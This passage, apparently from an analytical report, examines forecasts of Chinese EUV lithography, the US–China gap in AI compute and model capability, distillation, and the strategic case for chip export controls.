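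Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis predicted in March 2026 that by 2030 China would have fully domestic DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV machines. Low and colleagues object that "pre-commercial" could describe ASML's EUV machines at any point from 2006 to 2019. Patel's forecast is close to theirs if he meant machines like those of 2006, but far more optimistic if he meant machines like those of 2018.

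The table puts these forecasts on a common scale. It adds to each forecast date the time between the year ASML or its customers reached the same event and TSMC's 5 nm production in 2020.

| Forecast | Event | Date or odds | ASML's equivalent | Implied date of 5 nm production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, 2025 | A "fully functional" Chinese EUV machine | Median 2027 | 2006 to 2010 | 2037 to 2041 |
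| Patel, 2026 | "Pre-commercial" EUV machines | By 2030 | 2006 to 2019 | 2031 to 2044 |
| RAND Forecasting Initiative, 2024 | EUV machines that process 90 wafers an hour | 45% before 2030 | About 2017 | 45% before 2033 |
| Metaculus, 2026 | A Chinese fab using EUV in volume production | 87% before 2033 | 2019 | 87% before 2034 |
| Low and colleagues, 2026 | 5 nm production on Chinese EUV machines | 2037 to 2044 | 2020 | 2037 to 2044 |

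Wording can fully explain the gap between the first two rows. The Metaculus date of 2027 is ten years earlier than Low and colleagues' forecast, but the two are compatible if the 2027 machine is only a first prototype. Wording cannot explain the odds that RAND and Metaculus forecasters gave for production machines. They either expected China to move much faster than ASML did or had not thought about how long ASML took.

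Forecasts of "years behind" are also ambiguous about when the years start. *ASML CEO says China is 10 to 15 years behind* (Tom's Hardware) reports that ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told a Dutch newspaper in 2024 that because of the EUV ban China "will lag 10 to 15 years behind the West". If he meant a lag in the usual sense, China would make 5 nm chips with EUV 10 to 15 years after TSMC did, between 2030 and 2035. If he meant 10 to 15 years from the interview, the dates are 2034 to 2039. *Китай отстаёт от ASML на 15 лет* (Jin, 2026) reports Zeiss's September 2026 estimate of about 15 years, which could likewise mean 2035 or 2041. Both companies benefit when customers and investors believe that nobody will catch up with them soon.

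TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) reports that analysts at the bank UBS expect China to make immersion machines in high volume between 2028 and 2031, and think EUV is unlikely within a decade. The analysts match China's present abilities to ASML's in 2004, the year of its first immersion machine, while Low and colleagues matched Yuliangsheng's prototype to 2007. With the UBS match and a start in 2026, Low and colleagues' method would put 7 nm production on Chinese immersion machines between 2037 and 2040. This is compatible with UBS's forecast of high volume by 2031, because a factory can make many immersion machines that are not good enough for 7 nm.

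### Forecasting from one success

ASML is the only firm that has ever brought EUV machines to market. Nikon and Canon tried and failed, so the 13 years are how long it took the one firm that succeeded. A forecast based on that figure assumes that China will eventually make a machine that fabs want, which it may never do. Nikon makes good immersion DUV machines, but James reports that it sold only 11 in its 2024 financial year and none in the first three quarters of the next. @lithos_graphein thinks predictions that China will make the banned immersion machines by 2030 are wrong, because good technology is not enough to win a place in an advanced fab. But Beijing can reserve a place for its own toolmaker, which Japan never did for Nikon.

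A single case also can't show how much development times vary. The machine-matching method dates Chinese EUV to between 2037 and 2039. That range covers uncertainty about which ASML machine the prototype resembles, but not about whether China will take as long as ASML did. If China might plausibly need anywhere from half to twice ASML's 13 years, commercial production could arrive between about 2032 and 2051. The rough agreement between the two methods doesn't add much confidence, since both rely on ASML's history and end with the same TSMC production dates.

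The forecast is most useful as a check on very early dates. Anyone who expects commercial Chinese EUV by 2030 has to explain which parts of ASML's 13 years China can skip. Avoiding dead ends like xenon would save only some of that time.

### The record so far

In April 2020, Khan and Flynn predicted in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* that if the United States, Japan and the Netherlands withheld chipmaking equipment, China would find it "nearly impossible" to develop or maintain advanced chip factories. That condition was never met, so the prediction remains untested, even though SMIC was making 7 nm chips by 2022. CSIS notes that SMIC used DUV machines it had stockpiled from ASML. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future*, the US went on licensing equipment sales to SMIC after blacklisting it in 2020,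 and more than half of the immersion machines ASML sold in 2024 went to China. Khan and Flynn could not count on three governments agreeing to a full denial and enforcing it. Withholding EUV alone was never likely to stop China from making 7 nm chips, since TSMC had made its first ones without it.

Predictions about Chinese machines have mostly been too early. In 2002 a state programme assigned SMEE to build a dry 193 nm DUV machine. SMEE had a prototype by 2011 but has never sold the machine in quantity. Tom's Hardware lists reports that Huawei would start trial production of EUV machines in 2025 and mass production in 2026. No one has confirmed either.

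The crowd in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a Chinese organization produce DUV (ArFi) photolithography machines* (2024) did better, giving a 37% chance that China would have immersion machines able to process 140 wafers an hour before 2026. Public evidence suggests China did not, since SMIC was still testing Yuliangsheng's machine in late 2025. The crowd's squared error, the usual score for such forecasts, was 0.14. A perfect forecast scores 0, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. RAND also asked a panel of experts, who were slightly more accurate, according to ThinkTankWeekly's *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap* (2026). One question is too few to show that experts forecast better than crowds.

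CSET's 2021 study, *China's Progress in Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, has held up well. It identified lithography, measurement and inspection as the Chinese toolmakers' worst weaknesses, and four years later Chinese machines were still much scarcer in lithography and measurement than in etching and deposition. The CIA's 1980 forecast for Soviet computers was similar in that it was right about the direction, but the number of years it gave is hard to check.

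Within six weeks of the June 2026 forecast, The Information reported that a Shanghai company had started making immersion machines. ASML's shares fell more than 7%, and *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews, presented the news as an embarrassment for the forecasters. Low and colleagues' earliest date was 2032, not the mid-2030s, and it was for 7 nm machines in large-scale use. The new machines were still being tested for 28 nm chips. The forecast had already allowed for a Yuliangsheng machine in 2027 comparable to ASML's NXT:1950i of 2009. If the new machine, from Aishengna, is that good and arrived in 2026, the forecast's method brings the 7 nm dates forward by one year, to 2032 and 2035.

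That is still a year faster than forecast. Other Chinese schedules will be testable soon, starting with Aishengna's plan for about 20 machines in 2027. Jo reports that Langdao Silex promises to commercialise its EUV light source within three to five years, by 2031 at the latest, though Korean specialists doubt that China will have a viable EUV machine within a decade. In a proposal translated by Low and colleagues, a group of Chinese academics and executives from Naura and YMTC set out goals for the five-year plan that ends in 2030. They want stable production at 14 nm and a fully domestic 7 nm line in trial operation. The group is asking the state for money and so has reason to promise a lot, but it does not propose volume production at 7 nm by 2030.

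## What a hardware lag means for frontier AI

In most forecasts, China depends on foreign lithography machines into the 2030s. Until that changes, the shortage of machines holds back Chinese AI by limiting compute, the amount of calculation available for training and running models. A country's new compute each year is roughly the number of new chips multiplied by the performance of each, so moderate shortfalls in both combine into a large one. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. The average Nvidia chip does six to seven times as much calculation as the average Huawei chip. This puts Huawei's output at the equivalent of 880,000 Nvidia H100s and Nvidia's at 23 million, about 26 times as much.

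AI companies use compute to train models, to run the experiments that show how to train the next model, and to answer users' requests. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. A company that is short of chips has to choose among these uses. For these reasons, David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute in 2026, expects compute to be the decisive factor in the AI contest.

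### What three years cost

If the leader's output grows by a factor of g each year, a lag of L years puts the leader ahead by a factor of g^L. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that g was about 2.5 for AI compute, based on the chips sold each quarter. At that rate, a follower three years behind adds about a sixteenth as much new compute as the leader (2.5^3 is 15.6). When performance doubled every two years, the same lag put the leader ahead by a factor of only 2.8.

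Growth of 2.5-fold a year comes from both better chips and more of them, so L has to be the lag in total output, not just in the specifications of the best chip. The table gives the lag implied by each of three measured gaps. The second row compares Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia with SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the Chinese site at 81,000 H100 equivalents, 7% of Colossus 2. The third row uses Epoch AI's *AI chips*, which estimates from customs records where the world's AI compute has ended up since 2022.

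| What is compared | American side | Chinese side | Ratio | Implied lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's and Huawei's output in 2026, in H100 equivalents | 23 million | 880,000 | 26 | 3.6 years |
| Colossus 2 and Horinger, in H100 equivalents | about 1.2 million | 81,000 | 14 | 2.9 years |
| Share of the world's AI compute since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | 7 | 2.2 years |

The first and last rows differ largely because China has imported so many chips, legally or not. If most of the about 880,000 chips that Washington licensed in six months were H200s, which calculate as fast as H100s, they would have matched Huawei's entire output for 2026. CFR estimated that three million H200s would give China more compute than it could make at home until 2028 or 2029. But in another count, Epoch AI found that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the compute in leading AI chips at the end of 2025, and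 that their share was falling. That count is based on sales to mainland customers, while customs records may also include chips that came through other countries.

Huawei partly makes up for its weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 chips, against 72 in Nvidia's comparable rack, which cuts the time that chips spend waiting for data. Such a system uses a lot of electricity. Horinger draws about 2.1 kilowatts per H100 equivalent, roughly 50% more than a server full of real H100s. China can probably supply that power, since it leads the United States in energy infrastructure according to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026), but its companies still need the chips.

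Several other factors make the real gap larger than the table suggests. Huawei's 2026 output relies on stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory, and Epoch AI thinks that with only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China made that year, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. Huawei's software is also less mature, so its chips spend more time idle. Memory and connections between chips matter more for AI agents, which work through long tasks step by step. By Epoch AI's measure, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while ordinary compute grew 2.6-fold, so a one-year lag may leave a country nearly twice as far behind in agent capacity as in ordinary compute.

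National shares of AI compute are also a poor guide to the largest training run a country can manage because, as Epoch AI noted in May 2026, most AI compute probably does not go to the leading laboratories. Suppose the biggest American laboratory uses a tenth of American compute, or 7% of the world's. China could match it by giving one laboratory most of its own 10% of the world's compute, much as Soviet planners gave scarce mainframes to priority users. This would leave every other Chinese company short of compute.

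### How far behind the models are

The gap between Chinese and American models is much smaller than the gap between the two countries' chips. Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed the American frontier on that index by seven months on average, and never by less than four or more than 14.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), got a similar answer when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the strongest Chinese model it had evaluated. It rated V4 about level with OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months older. On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 matched American models only two months older. The difference came partly from tests DeepSeek did not report, including a private one in which a model rewrites software in another programming language. V4 scored 44% on that test and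 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI belongs to a government that wants its controls to look effective, but it chose its tests before it saw the results. It also found that the gap was widening, although The Decoder cited independent measurements showing a roughly constant gap.

In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3, and many observers concluded that China had closed the gap with American AI. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute titled a report "China has caught up in frontier AI". Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat the best American models in tests of front-end coding. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reported that K3 came third on a broader index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

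Hacking tests gave a different result. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 on average in a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In another test, the models had to turn 41 known flaws in web-browser software into working attacks. The American models took full control in 20 of the 41 cases on average, and K3 in none. These were preliminary tests in one field, and hacking may be a weak spot for K3. Public versions of American models refuse much of this work, so a company that trains its models on their answers would find little to copy.

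Press reports often give the gap as a percentage. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence figure of 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3% in October and called it the lowest on record, although Stanford's AI Index had already reported 2.7% in April. These figures evidently measure different things, and none can be converted into months. A percentage gap also shrinks when the questions are easy. On one mathematics test in CAISI's set, V4 scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%, but on the hacking test they scored about 32% and 71%.

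Four to eight months is a reasonable summary of the measurements up to the summer of 2026. They cover only public models, so they miss any that either side has not released. They also describe models that Chinese laboratories trained while they could still rent American chips abroad.

### What can stand in for chips

Chinese laboratories are two to four years behind in hardware but only months behind in models, so something must be making up for the missing chips. Efficiency is one possible explanation. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, with about 4 × 10^24 operations. That is a fifth of what OpenAI used for GPT-4, released in March 2023, yet Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145 on the index and GPT-4 scored 126. Such estimates usually leave out failed experiments before the final run, so the full saving may be smaller.

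American laboratories have made the same kind of gain. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a small model released in August 2025, took about as much training compute as K2 Thinking and scored 140. GPT-5, from the same month, scored 150 and may have used about 16 times as much compute, though Epoch AI calls that estimate speculative. If a better method doubles what every chip can do in both countries, a country with a seventh of the compute still has a seventh. Efficiency narrows the gap only when the follower finds something that the leader does not know, or when the task has a fixed size, so that compute beyond what it requires gives no advantage.

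A second substitute is distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) treats it as one of the main ways Chinese developers get around their shortage of compute. The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* cites Anthropic's finding that Chinese companies had drawn over 16 million exchanges from its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, with MiniMax accounting for more than 13 million of the exchanges. Distillation saves compute because the American laboratory has already run the experiments needed to make its model answer well.

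The institute argues that Chinese models have trailed by a steady few months since early 2025 because copying a new American model takes that long. But laboratories that read the same papers and rent the same chips as their rivals, a little later, would also trail by a fairly constant time. In September 2026 federal agencies accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, but analysts quoted in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) said this was not the only explanation for the companies' progress. A laboratory that mostly imitates a model through distillation will also find it hard to surpass that model.

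The effect of published research is harder to assess because nobody can say how many months it saves either side. American companies and universities published many of the basic methods behind today's models, and Chinese laboratories publish theirs, often with the models. Each side can read the other's papers, so open publication mostly helps whoever is behind on a particular method.

Chinese companies have shown the value of renting chips abroad more clearly than that of any other substitute. Moonshot usually goes about six months between major releases. It expects that gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all access to overseas compute, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), which relied on unnamed sources. Suppose each new Moonshot model is five months behind the frontier at release. The company's average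 lag would be eight months with a release every six months and 11 months with one every 12 months, even though the lag at release stayed the same.

In November 2026 Washington restricted rented chips just as American laboratories were cracking down on distillation. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, predicts that the American lead will grow from between three and six months to nine, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also gives nine months as the upper end. Both predictions were made within weeks of the change. If the lead does grow during 2027, that would be good evidence that rented chips and American models' answers had been keeping it smaller, though it would not show which mattered more.

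### Why the date of very powerful AI matters

A lead of a few months or years is worth much more at some times than at others. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser when the controls on AI chips began, and Tal Feldman build an argument around this in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2026). They ask whether AI will progress to superintelligence, meaning AI that far outpaces humans and can improve itself, or level off for a long time; whether rivals can easily copy a breakthrough; and whether China is really racing for the frontier. The answers combine into eight possible worlds.

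In their view, chip controls matter most if superintelligence is achievable, copying is hard and China is racing. Even a narrow lead could then be decisive, and Washington would tighten controls "to the limits of enforceability". If copying is easy, the value of controls depends on why it is easy. Controls would be nearly useless if China had built its own alternative to American chips, but would still give the United States more time if China relied on distillation or theft. The record so far looks most like the second case, since Chinese laboratories match American models within months but remain years behind in chips.

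Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) accepts the framework but draws the opposite conclusion. It argues that scaling, or improving models by adding data and compute, "seems to have hit a wall". If so, strict controls would make American firms lose the world's largest chip market to Chinese chips that keep improving, without a decisive gain to justify the loss. The premise now looks weak. On CAISI's scale, the American frontier rose from about 800 points with GPT-5 to 1,260 with GPT-5.5 in about eight months. That gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times GPT-5's odds of solving a given task, and stronger models followed within months.

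The conditional argument survives the bad premise, because progress can be fast and superintelligence still be decades away. A simple calculation shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose the controls cost an amount C in lost sales and a stronger Chinese chip industry, whatever happens. Suppose they bring a benefit B only if very powerful AI arrives while they still bind, which has probability p. They are then worthwhile if

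p > C/B.

Controls are justified by a 5% chance of an early arrival if their benefit would be 20 times their cost, but the chance has to exceed 50% if the benefit would be only twice the cost. People who expect a decisive and lasting advantage from arriving first will therefore favour controls even when they think an early arrival unlikely.

The controls can also change p. The Cipher Brief argues that they have already pushed China to replace foreign suppliers sooner. If so, the controls will stop binding earlier, and very powerful AI is more likely to arrive too late for them to matter. On present forecasts they would still bind in 2030, when Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years, but they could have lost much of their force by the 2040s. The late 2030s are the hardest period to judge, because Chinese EUV machines might be entering production around then.

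A delay can also be useful to people who want American laboratories to slow down so that safety research can catch up, but who worry that China would overtake them. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) point out that today's gap does not show how long a slowdown could last before China caught up, because part of Chinese progress comes from American chips and models. If American laboratories slowed down, their rivals would have fewer new models to learn from. If the American frontier stood still and Chinese laboratories, working without that help, moved at half their present speed, a seven-month gap would take 14 months to close. How fast Chinese laboratories could advance alone depends heavily on their own compute, so the chip controls may determine how long a slowdown could safely last.

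### If adoption matters more than the frontier

Others doubt that the best model is the right thing to measure. A country might gain more from using good models in factories, hospitals and offices than from having the best one for half a year. Brookings describes Chinese programmes such as "AI Plus" as aimed at this kind of use. Sullivan and Feldman also think that if superintelligence is achievable but China is not racing for it, Beijing would probably turn American breakthroughs into cheap products and export them.

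A shortage of chips does less damage to such a strategy because the cost of any fixed level of performance falls quickly. Epoch AI finds that it drops between ninefold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. At the slowest rate, if China had a seventh of America's compute, it could serve as many users as the United States by using models about 11 months older. Models that old may be good enough for sorting invoices or checking welds.

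Export controls are weaker still against Chinese models used abroad. Moonshot and DeepSeek publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so a company in Brazil or Indonesia can run them on whatever chips it can get. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 on Nvidia's H200 and B200 chips. China's chip shortage limits how many foreign users Chinese companies can serve themselves, but it does not stop foreigners from using the models.

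Compute still matters for adopting AI at home and making money from it. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Low prices and free models explain some of the gap, and a shortage of chips to serve customers may explain more. The case for adoption is weakest for tasks in which an opponent is using AI too. A Chinese bank that defends its network with an 11-month-old model may face attackers with a newer one.
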